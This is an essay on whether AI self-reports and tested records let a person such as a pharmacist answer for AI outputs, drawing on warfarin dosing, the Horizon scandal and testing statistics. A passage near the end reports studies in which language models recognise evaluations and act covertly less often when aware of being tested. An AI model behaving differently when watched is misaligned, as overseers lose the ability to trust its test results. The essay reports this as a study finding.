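# Whether an AI system can explain its own reliability well enough for a person to answer for its outputs

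## What it means to answer for an AI's output

People now sign for work that AI systems produce, such as drug doses, court filings, software and decisions to refuse credit. The signature identifies the person to ask if the work turns out to be wrong. Many systems also supply a statement about how far to trust the work, such as a percentage, a list of reasons or a warning that information is missing. Anything of this kind that a system outputs about itself is a self-report. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether self-reports can give a person good grounds for signing and, if not, what she would need.

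### A pharmacist and 10,000 doses

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to propose doses of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The system proposes 10,000 doses a year, and a pharmacist must sign each one before a nurse gives it. Over 250 working days, that is 40 signatures a day. If she did nothing else in an eight-hour shift, she would have twelve minutes for each.

*Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?* (Alaqab, Alfaqeeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of AI dosing for drugs that a fairly small change in dose can make useless or dangerous. Eight of the studies were on warfarin. Too little warfarin risks a clot and too much risks a bleed, so doctors adjust the dose using a blood test, the international normalized ratio (INR), which rises as the blood clots more slowly. For many patients they aim for an INR between 2 and 3, but *Machine Learning for Warfarin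 Therapy*, a 2025 review, reports that traditional dosing brings only 55 to 65% of patients into range. An AI system could therefore improve a good deal on ordinary practice and still be wrong often. Even if 99 of every 100 proposed doses were right, a pharmacist who signed off on 10,000 a year would approve 100 wrong ones.

*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026), an editorial from a hospital in Costa Rica, describes part of what a pharmacist would need to know to sign off on an AI recommendation in good conscience. It proposes that the system should disclose the patient data, assumptions and clinical guidance behind a recommendation before anyone acts on it. The system should also name any missing fact that could change the dose, such as kidney function or a recent laboratory result. These disclosures would help the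 pharmacist with the patient in front of her, but they would not show how often such recommendations are right. For that, the editorial recommends that hospitals run their own evaluations and show pharmacists the results.

### Three things an explanation can be about

If an AI system proposes cutting a patient's warfarin from 5 mg a day to 3 mg, the pharmacist can ask why the system proposed 3 mg, why 3 mg is right for this patient, and how often the system's proposals are right. People call the answer to any of these questions an explanation, but a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

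Explaining why the system proposed 3 mg of warfarin means identifying the causes, namely which entries in the record led the calculation to that dose. Justifying the dose requires reasons why 3 mg is right, for instance that the patient has just started an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) separates the two using a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which justify the act. The paper gives the analogy of an appeals judge, who assesses only whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover what truly moved the trial judge. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, observes that a customer who asks a bank why it refused her a credit card likewise wants a justification, not merely a list of causes.

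Suppose engineers trace the proposal and find that the system cut the dose because the request came from the surgical ward, where most patients in its training data happened to take less. This explanation is true and complete, but it gives the pharmacist no reason to think that 3 mg is right. Fully understanding a system can even be a reason to trust it less. Babic and colleagues describe a simple program for allocating organs that is fair and open in every respect except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car.

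Suppose the system still cuts the dose because of the patient's ward, but the patient is also taking the antibiotic. The dose is right, and the pharmacist can show why from the chart and a textbook. Her justification is sound, although it has nothing to do with how the system calculated the dose. But she has no reason to expect the same cut for the next patient on that antibiotic, who may be in a different ward.

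A system can also have a good record without an explanation for its outputs. Babic and colleagues note that doctors have trusted paracetamol for decades without a full account of how it relieves pain. If the pharmacist knew that 99 of every 100 proposals were right, she could sign for much the same reason. But if the patient's daughter asked why her mother was getting 3 mg, the pharmacist could only quote that figure. Conversely, a new system might give both the true cause of Monday's dose and a sound reason for it, while nobody knew how well it would do on Tuesday.

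A system's tested record also means little unless it specifies the cases and conditions it covers. A system's reliability is how often its outputs are right for a stated kind of case under stated conditions. Its tested record is its results on cases whose right answers someone established independently of the system. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models that score well under training conditions can fail badly in use. Accuracy can also vary between tasks within one project. *Development of a system to support warfarin dose decisions*, from 2021, describes a neural network that predicted hospital patients' INR on the fifth day from the four days before. Its predictions were within 0.3 of the true value in 84.0% of 12,673 cases, compared with 81.9% for ten expert physicians on 2,000 predictions. When the network generated tables of doses and expected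 results, its predictions for the eighth day were within 0.3 in only 53.4% of 842 cases.

It also matters what "right" means. Alaqab and colleagues found studies that scored a system by measures such as the share of its doses within 20% of the target, and they warn that a good score on such measures doesn't necessarily mean healthier patients. Only three of the 14 studies in *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* reported any safety outcome, and none was large enough to detect a difference in major bleeding, the outcome the pharmacist will have to answer for.

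Which explanation is adequate depends on who is asking. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) ties adequacy to the listener's goals and abilities. Someone who wants to build a copy of a Lego castle needs instructions, and an account that satisfies an expert may be impenetrable to a layperson. Even all three explanations together would not oblige the pharmacist to sign. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) describes trust as involving a decision to accept an output and act on it. That decision depends partly on what is at stake and how much risk a person will bear. Given the same evidence, the pharmacist might reasonably sign for a robust patient and refuse to sign for one who bled last month.

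### Answering, blame and liability

Once the pharmacist has signed, people will call her responsible for the dose, but they may mean different things. They may mean that she is answerable, so they can ask her to justify the dose and she owes them a reply. They may also mean that she deserves blame, or that she is liable, with a legal duty to pay for harm or accept a sanction.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) holds that the person in charge owes an answer before anything else, and that blame is considered only if the answer fails. A pharmacist, for example, can successfully answer for a dose in two ways. She can justify it by showing that it was right given everything known at the time, or she can offer an excuse by showing that it was wrong but that she could not have known. So even if the patient bleeds, she can be fully answerable for the dose without anyone having good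 reason to blame her.

Liability follows its own rules because it serves a different purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes the legal analyses as meeting a need to compensate those who have been harmed, and the law may make a hospital pay even if nobody there did anything blameworthy. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a 2026 interview study, a consultant psychiatrist asked, "If I follow the AI's recommendation and the patient is harmed, am I liable?" The psychiatrist guessed yes, as the clinician of record, but Jordanian law did not settle who would be liable if the recommendation itself was wrong.

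### The conditions of responsibility, and what opacity does to them

Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for an outcome only if she helped to cause it, had control over what she did, and was aware of what might follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives a similar list, and *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) builds a formal definition from the same conditions.

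Causation is easy to establish here, because no dose reaches the patient without the pharmacist's signature. Her control is a matter of degree. She can refuse to sign, but Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues note that human review can range from dismissing an alert to making an independent assessment with the power to reject the system's output. They add that a hospital should not pass responsibility to individual pharmacists who have no say in choosing, restricting or suspending the system.

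An opaque system threatens the awareness condition most directly. A system is opaque when people cannot follow its path from input to output. Secrecy is at most part of the problem. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) points out that we have access to every operation a neural network performs, but there are too many to survey, and no single one has a meaning that a person can easily read. As a result, mistakes are hard to anticipate and generally come to light through testing. For example, Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway.

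Müller treats opacity as a relation between a system and a particular person, and so distinguishes cases by who does not know why the system gave its output. In shallow opacity, the institution could find out why but does not tell the person affected. In black-box opacity, the experts do not know either. In deep opacity, they could not find out even with their best efforts. If the supplier of the dosing system is withholding its method, the hospital can demand disclosure in the contract, but the supplier cannot disclose what it does not know.

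How much this excuses the pharmacist depends on what kind of awareness blame requires. In Beckers's example, a hotel guest who causes a short circuit by turning on a light is not responsible, because he could not have known that he would. The pharmacist has a weaker excuse, because she knows that some of the 10,000 doses are wrong, even though she cannot tell which. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes an ongoing dispute over whether blame requires actual awareness that one is doing wrong or only the capacity for that awareness. If the capacity is enough, a pharmacist who could have spotted a missing kidney result in two minutes is not excused by having failed to look.

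The first test in Beckers's definition, which he wrote for AI systems as agents, is whether the agent did what it estimated would make the bad outcome least likely. If we apply this test to the pharmacist, and she has good evidence that the system errs less often than she does, she could sign, see the patient bleed, and still pass, provided that a closer look at the chart would not have lowered the risk further. But without a tested record for the system or some way of judging the single dose, she has no estimate to act on, and her power to refuse is of little use because she cannot tell when to refuse.

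### How the systems produce their answers

Whether the system itself can supply what the pharmacist lacks depends partly on what kind of system it is. A language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, processes text as short pieces called tokens. The network calculates a probability for every token that might come next, and the program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers set the network's internal numbers by training it to predict very large amounts of text, then by further training that rewards good answers. If the pharmacist types "Why 3 mg?", the same procedure generates a reply from the text so far, including her question. The reply may describe what produced the dose, but the procedure does not guarantee that it does. Nor does it guarantee that a statement such as "I am 95% sure" is accurate. Many models also write out their reasoning,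 called a chain of thought, before the answer. This text can influence the dose because the model uses it as input when calculating the answer, but it is generated in the same way and may omit other things that influenced the dose.

A fixed-purpose classifier takes a set list of inputs, such as age, weight, certain genes and recent INR values, and returns a score for each of a few possible answers, such as 0.93 that 3 mg will bring the patient into range. The same calculation produces the score and the answer, and anyone with enough past cases can compare such scores with what happened. A language model also calculates probabilities, but they concern which token comes next, and a high probability for "3" does not by itself mean that 3 mg is a safe dose. The classifier does not generate a written explanation of its answer. If the hospital wants reasons, it must run a second program, such as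 LIME, which Babic and colleagues describe. LIME fits a straight-line formula that gives the same result as the classifier for this one patient, and reports the weights in that formula. The weights would differ for another patient, because a straight line can match a curve at one point without following it elsewhere.

### Four views and the questions between them

Four views compete over what the pharmacist's signature needs behind it.

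1. Alex London, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, whose arguments Buijsman sets out, hold that she may trust a dose because a sufficiently reliable process produced it, with no account of how the process works. To prefer a system that explains itself but errs more often is, for London, to accept avoidable harm to patients.
2. Kate Vredenburgh, Seth Lazar and others reply that people are entitled to the reasons for decisions that shape their lives, so that they can plead their case, make plans and contest mistakes. Good results do not cancel that entitlement, because those who hold power over others owe them a justification even when they use it well.
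3. Another view, which grew out of experiments on people working with AI advice, is that the pharmacist should check the dose and not the system. An explanation is worth having if it makes a wrong dose easier to catch, and otherwise it gives her nothing to sign on.
4. On the most sceptical view, nobody can fairly hold her responsible for errors that she could neither foresee nor prevent, whatever she has signed. Her signature then makes her what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, which in AIhub's summary absorbs blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

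Part of this disagreement is about values, which no experiment can settle, but the rest depends on facts. One question is whether a system's stated confidence is accurate, so that doses marked 95% certain are right about 95 times in 100. If it is, the pharmacist could spend her twelve minutes on the doses the system is less sure of, and she would have something closer to knowledge of each dose than an average record gives her. Another is whether the reasons a system states describe what in fact produced the dose. If they do, those who demand reasons for each decision could accept the system's own account far more readily. A third is whether people use confidence and reasons well, following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. If pharmacists cannot do this even with accurate information, checking the output will not protect patients, and the sceptics about signatures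 will have the stronger argument.

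## Infallibility, and the view that a tested record is enough

The simplest standard the pharmacist could set is that the dosing system is never wrong. She could then sign all 10,000 doses unread, without needing the system's reasons or its confidence. Hardly anyone defends this standard in print, but people often apply it without noticing when they give up on a machine over a mistake they would forgive in a colleague. London, Durán and Jongsma would instead require good evidence that the system's errors are rare enough.

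### The case for infallibility, and why it fails

A machine repeats its mistakes everywhere it is used. A pharmacist who wrongly believes that an antibiotic has no effect on warfarin will give the wrong dose to her own patients who take both, until somebody corrects her. If 500 hospitals use a dosing system with the same flaw, such patients will get the wrong dose in all 500. Checking a dose with a second copy of the program also helps less than checking it with a second pharmacist. If two pharmacists each get 2 doses in 100 wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same dose only 4 times in 10,000. Two copies of a program that gets 1 dose in 100 wrong will both be wrong 100 times in 10,000, because they make the same mistakes.

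We also cannot punish a machine. A pharmacist may lose her licence over a careless dose, so she has a reason to double-check, and an injured patient has someone to hold accountable. If we tolerate human error partly because we can punish it, we need some other reason to accept a machine, and infallibility would certainly be sufficient.

These are good reasons to want fewer errors from a system than from a person, to look for them sooner, and to settle in advance who pays, but they don't justify requiring zero errors. The supplier can correct a flaw in every copy of a program in a day, which nobody can do with a false belief spread among thousands of pharmacists, and the law can sanction the company that sold the system or the hospital that installed it. If we insist on infallibility, patients get ordinary dosing in the meantime, which leaves more than a third of warfarin patients out of range.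 Human experts make mistakes too, as the physicians in the 2021 warfarin study did, so if signing required infallibility, no pharmacist could sign for her own doses either.

The demand is probably impossible to meet for warfarin. Two patients with identical charts can respond differently to 3 mg if one forgets a tablet or changes her diet. Any method that gives the same dose for the same chart will then be wrong about one of them.

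In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Alan Turing (1947) told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He was answering an objection from logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can sort every provable formula from every unprovable one with certainty, so a machine built to do this must sometimes give no answer. A mathematician, according to the objection, would keep looking for new methods of proof and ought to decide in the end. Turing replied that we could instead let the machine give an occasional wrong answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and we give them another chance. He added that the theorems do not settle how much intelligence a machine could show if it made no pretence of infallibility.

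People who quote that sentence alone tend to apply it too broadly. It concerns problems that no mechanical method is sure to settle, which excludes many useful problems, such as multiplying two numbers. The trade-off between making errors and giving no answer does apply to dosing. A supplier could build a system that is almost never wrong by having it propose doses only for the easiest patients, but the pharmacist would then have to work out the difficult doses without it.

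Someone calculating by hand can usually judge by common sense how accurate the answer is, but Turing said that with a digital computer, the bounds of error must rest on proved inequalities. He also wanted programs to check frequently that quantities that should be equal were equal and, if a check failed, to stop and display which one.

### Horizon, and the presumption that a computer works

Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in 1999, gave its users no such warning. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches, had to answer for any money missing from their accounts, and faults in Horizon made money appear missing when it was not. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports over 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025)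 reports over 900 wrongful prosecutions. Many of the accused went to prison for theft or false accounting.

A change in the law made these convictions easier. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who wanted to use computer records in court first had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission recommended repeal, and since 2000 criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. EMM Legal's *‘Hard Cases Make Bad Laws’* quotes the government's description of the rule, "the computer is always right". According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had argued for the change. The journal cites Paul Marshall, who argues that the Commission wrongly assumed that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them.

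In law, a sub-postmaster could rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault. But the Post Office held that evidence. It knew of bugs that would not be apparent to branch staff, and it did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. A group of sub-postmasters established in a civil case in 2019 that Horizon was unreliable. The Court of Appeal began overturning convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. Jo Hamilton, one of those wrongly convicted, said in Computer Weekly's *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence* that the prosecution should have had to prove that the computer was working.

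The Ministry of Justice sees the cause somewhat differently. When it announced a review of the presumption in January 2025, in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, it blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and pointed out that no rule about computers can stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, but concealment worked as well as it did because the Post Office did not have to prove that its computer system was reliable. The ministry accepts that changing the presumption would put more of the burden on whoever supplies the evidence.

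The dispute has since spread to older software. In June 2026, Flinders reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office was opposing appeals against convictions linked to Capture, the program some branches used before Horizon. Its chairman argued that it was unclear how much those convictions had relied on Capture's figures. Probable Futures, an academic project, told the ministry's review that both the old rule and the presumption are out of date now that courts hear evidence from AI systems whose outputs are only probable.

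Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and most of its figures may well have been right, but that would not have protected the accused. Suppose 10,000 branches close their accounts each month, the software reports a false shortfall in 1 set of accounts in 1,000, and ten branches a month really do lose money to theft. The software is right 99.9% of the time, yet half of the shortfalls it reports are false. A prosecutor who looks only at branches with shortfalls needs to know how reliable the system is for those branches, and cannot learn this from its overall record.

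### Trusting what works without knowing why

London's case for relying on a tested record begins with the fact that much of medicine already relies on one. As with paracetamol, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have given lithium to steady patients' moods for decades without agreeing on how it works. Doctors also often go beyond the published evidence when they adjust a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses, relying on judgements they could not fully explain.

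London also argues that explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much surrounding tissue in cancer patients, because in theory this would make a recurrence less likely. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol to prevent it, but they developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group. London concludes that when causal knowledge is as patchy as it is in medicine, a careful trial is better evidence than a plausible account of how a treatment works.

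A standard counterexample is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used those ratings to decide who could go home might have killed people. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, and that the danger came from using it for a different decision that nobody had tested. Regulators should therefore approve a system for a stated task, as they approve a drug for a stated illness, and compare it with current practice in trials that measure patients' health.

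The reply is correct but leaves out how one would discover the danger. A trial could expose the danger only by sending people with asthma home and seeing what happened. Someone who can read the model's weights may spot the problem before any patient is at risk. So even if a record is what finally justifies relying on a system, looking inside the system can help us decide which tests to run and which uses to rule out.

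In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. She argues that "interpretable" has no settled meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified belief or freedom from discrimination, which they would do better to pursue directly. A hospital that suspects its system of underdosing women, for example, can compare the results for women and men without understanding the network. Krishnan's advice works well for aims that can be checked in the results, but less well for a patient who wants to know why she in particular is getting 3 mg. Buijsman, among others, denies that accuracy can replace such an explanation.

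### Computational reliabilism

Durán supplied the theory behind this position by adapting process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of justified belief. On this account, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to yield true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine: a good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

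In *Grounds for trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek apply the idea to computer simulations, which run through far too many steps for anyone to inspect. They call the result computational reliabilism.

On Goldman's account, a process can justify a belief even if the believer has no idea that the process is reliable. The pharmacist could then be justified in believing that 3 mg is right and still have nothing to tell the patient's daughter. Durán and Formanek, by contrast, require researchers to have reasons for trusting the methods by which they judge a simulation reliable, though they admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends. Anyone who has to answer for a dose needs such reasons too, because she must be able to show other people that the process behind it is reliable.

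Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the results agree with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several models with different structures and see whether the same result appears in all of them. One team compared a simulation of an epidemic in Italy that represented individual people with another that divided the population into a grid.
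- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have failed.
- Expert knowledge, which is weak evidence alone, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and regroups the indicators under three headings. Technical performance covers accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and the lessons of past failures, such as that of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses. It had been inadequately tested, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. Scientific practice covers whether the system draws on the concepts, theories and experts of its field. The third heading, which Durán calls the social construction of reliability, covers testing, replication and dispute by other researchers. For example,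 when an AI system called BenevolentAI picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19, other scientists warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the team behind the proposal accepted that it held only under certain conditions.

Durán illustrates why accuracy is not enough with a neural network that was supposed to recognise criminals by their faces. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on some 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without a conviction, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.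 Durán holds that it still gave nobody a reason to believe that a given person was a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to either. Inspecting it would only have revealed which facial features it used.

AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen photograph from the criminal group a higher score than one from the other group. Durán instead takes it to mean that about 95% of the classifications were right. The difference matters outside the laboratory. Suppose the network flags 90% of criminals and 10% of everyone else. In Wu and Zhang's collection, where about four people in ten were in the criminal group, about 85% of those flagged would belong to that group. In a crowd of 10,000 that contains 100 criminals, the network would flag 90 criminals and 990 other people, so only about 8% of those flagged would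 be criminals.

Much of Durán's verdict therefore follows from reading the record properly, without any theory of crime. His further indicators help most in judging whether a record will hold for new cases. Pharmacologists know how genes and other drugs alter warfarin's effect, which is a reason to expect a dosing system that uses those facts to keep working for new patients. No comparable knowledge connects the distance between someone's eyes with theft.

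The theory's main weakness is that it does not measure how reliable a system is. Durán and Formanek say they cannot measure how much reliability each source confers, and Durán leaves open how to weigh indicators that conflict. A supplier could point to distinguished engineers, a published method and a lively scientific debate without helping the hospital learn how many doses will be wrong. In their 2021 article on medical AI, Durán and Jongsma also concede that a reliable result gives a doctor grounds for belief, but that she must deliberate separately about whether to act on it.

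### How much a clean test proves

Testing gives an estimate of the system's error rate, but a perfect result doesn't prove that the rate is zero. Suppose the hospital runs the system on 3,000 cases for which experts have independently settled the right dose, and finds no errors. A system that gets one dose in 5,000 wrong would pass this test more often than not.

If the error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves reasonably open, set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

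(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 cases without an error, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The 95% is a property of the test method. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, at most one such test in twenty would find no errors. At 10,000 doses a year, the result is compatible with up to 10 wrong doses. Whether 10 is few enough depends on how much harm a wrong dose does and what the alternative is.

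A few errors raise the bound quickly. If testing finds two errors, the bound is the error rate at which two or fewer would turn up only 5% of the time, and the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3.

| Errors in 3,000 cases | Best estimate of wrong doses a year | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong doses a year at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 in 630 | 16 |
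| 2 | 7 | 1 in 480 | 21 |
| 5 | 17 | 1 in 285 | 35 |

The supplier cannot return to the top row by fixing the two faults and rerunning the same 3,000 cases. The engineers now know those cases, so a clean second run would show little more than that the repairs worked. The supplier needs new cases to learn anything about the rest of the system.

About 3,000 cases are enough to tell whether a system beats a pharmacist who errs once in a hundred doses, but far too few to reliably detect rare disasters. If the system proposed 30 mg of warfarin instead of 3 mg once in 100,000 doses, a test of 3,000 doses would have a 97% chance of missing the fault. One hospital would see it about once in ten years, but a hundred hospitals of the same size would together see ten cases a year. To support a claim of fewer than one error in a million, the hospital would need 3 million error-free cases. An expert who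 took twelve minutes to settle each case would need 300 working years.

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined this problem for flight software on which lives depend, where the target is about one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the system would fail only if all the versions failed together. Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives a very low combined rate, but the calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

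Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the point differently in the same year. They showed that if we know only that a program has run for some time without failing, we should give it only about an even chance of running as long again. The same reasoning applies to doses. If every error rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start, then after n clean cases the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean doses, the pharmacist should expect a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will be clean, and only a 23% chance of a faultless year of 10,000 doses.

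Stronger claims need other evidence, such as a mathematical proof that a certain failure cannot occur. Turing noticed this difference in 1947, when he said that one could estimate a calculation's error by repeating it with random changes in the rounding, but that this would leave much in doubt and could only help the mathematician, not replace him. Nobody can prove that a neural network always proposes the right dose, because nobody can write down exactly what the right dose is for every patient. But the hospital can add a few lines of ordinary code that block any dose above a fixed limit. Those lines are short enough to verify completely, and they protect against the 30 mg error better than millions of tests would.

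### What the number takes for granted

The 3/n bound holds only if the test cases are independent and resemble the cases to come. If the 3,000 doses came from 300 patients with ten doses each, a mistake about one patient would probably recur in all ten doses. The test might then provide little more evidence than 300 separate cases, which support a bound of only 1 in 100. A test with no errors overall may also include too few cases from a particular group to show much about that group. If 60 of the 3,000 doses were for patients with kidney failure, the bound for such patients is 3 in 60, or 5%.

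A system may also be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán draws this conclusion from IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations in South Korea and Denmark matched the judgement of local doctors. A hospital in Seoul therefore could not simply rely on the American record, although disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove that the system was wrong.

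The system must also remain the one that the hospital tested. London's comparison with drugs is weakest here, because next year's lithium tablet will contain the same compound as the tablets in the trials, while a supplier can change a program overnight. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, released three months apart under the same name. GPT-4's accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5's accuracy rose. If the supplier of the dosing system updates it every month, each version will produce only about 830 doses before it is replaced. Even if none of those doses is wrong, they support an upper bound on the error rate of only about 1 in 280. The hospital can rerun its old test cases after every update, which takes little work once experts have settled the answers,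 provided that the supplier never trains the system on those cases.

Someone also has to notice the errors. If reviewers spot only half of the wrong doses, a test of 3,000 doses in which they find no errors supports an upper bound on the error rate of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. In daily use, the share of errors noticed may be even lower. A patient on warfarin can bleed even on the right dose, so when a wrong dose causes a bleed, people may not suspect the system. Horizon's record looked good for years partly because the Post Office blamed the software's errors on theft.

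A newer worry with language models is that they may behave differently when they recognise a test. A fixed-purpose classifier receives the same few numbers in a test as on the ward, but a language model receives text, which may reveal that it is a test, for instance by being tidier than a real request. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 warned that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which made testing before release less dependable.

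Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes what the system does, and in 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found that it can. They trained two OpenAI models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from users. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning also mentioned being tested, and the models acted covertly less often when the researchers made them more aware of this and more often when the researchers made them less aware. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

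These experiments concerned misconduct, and they give no direct reason to think a model calculates doses less accurately for real patients. They matter more for the parts of the pharmacist's record that depend on candour, such as whether the system reports that a kidney result is missing or makes one up. More tests of the same kind would not help, because a cue that lets the system recognise one test case may let it recognise all 3,000.

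A hospital can reduce the problem with a silent trial, in which the system proposes doses for current patients but pharmacists set the doses without using its proposals. The requests come from the same wards through the same software as usual, so they contain few clues that this is a test. At 40 doses a day, 3,000 cases would take 15 weeks. Where the system and the pharmacist disagree, though, the patient's next INR will show only how the pharmacist's dose turned out, so experts will have to judge whether the system's dose would have been right.

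## The view that whoever answers for a decision needs its reasons

Suppose the hospital's silent trial finds the system right 99 times in 100. When the patient's daughter asks why her mother is getting 3 mg, the pharmacist can truthfully reply that the system is usually right. Many philosophers think that this doesn't answer the daughter's question, and that a pharmacist with nothing better to say should not have signed. The argument has three steps:

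1. To answer for a decision is to be able to justify it to the person it affects.
2. The system's record justifies a policy of using the system, but it gives no reason that is particular to this patient.
3. So whoever signs needs reasons for this patient's dose.

The second step is easy to overstate. A record of 99 in 100 is also evidence about this dose, and good evidence if the patient resembles those in the trial. But it contains nothing that she could dispute. A puzzle about legal proof from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen shows why this can matter. In one version, 990 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo climbed in without paying. Any given spectator is 99% likely to have cheated, yet a court should not fine a man just for being there. He is entitled to evidence about himself and a chance to rebut it. The daughter's case differs because she and the pharmacist both want the right dose, and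 a 99% chance of it is worth having whatever its basis. The argument is therefore more convincing when a decision goes against someone, as when a bank refuses a loan.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, make a similar distinction. A track record helps to justify using a model for everyone, while a person who contests a decision is concerned with her own case. Developers and institutions bear the burden of proving that the model is reliable, but the burden of finding an error in a decision falls on the person contesting it, and the model's average performance won't help her do that.

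### What people need the reasons for

In 2009 Washington, D.C. tried to improve its schools by introducing IMPACT, a model that rated teachers and helped officials decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and its method was secret, and teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) uses this case to argue that people need explanations to protect their interests within institutions that have power over them and that they cannot realistically avoid. She calls the ability to protect those interests informed self-advocacy, which includes influencing the rules, planning one's life around them, and getting mistakes corrected.

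Vredenburgh's right to explanation requires less than the argument above. Decision-makers must state the relevant rules in general terms, give the reasons for them, and tell people what usually leads to a better outcome. They must also provide free experts to help people use this information. They don't usually have to reveal what produced a particular decision. Her example is an Australian program for detecting welfare fraud, which spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. People with seasonal work therefore appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned none, and they received false debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their notices were wrong without being told how the program had produced each one.

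By this standard, the pharmacist could tell the daughter that the hospital lowers the warfarin dose when a patient starts this antibiotic, because the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect. The pharmacist would need to know that the system generally follows such a rule, but not that the rule produced this dose. Vredenburgh is stricter when the stakes are high and a decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to. In those cases, she would forbid opaque procedures that leave people no way to learn how to comply.

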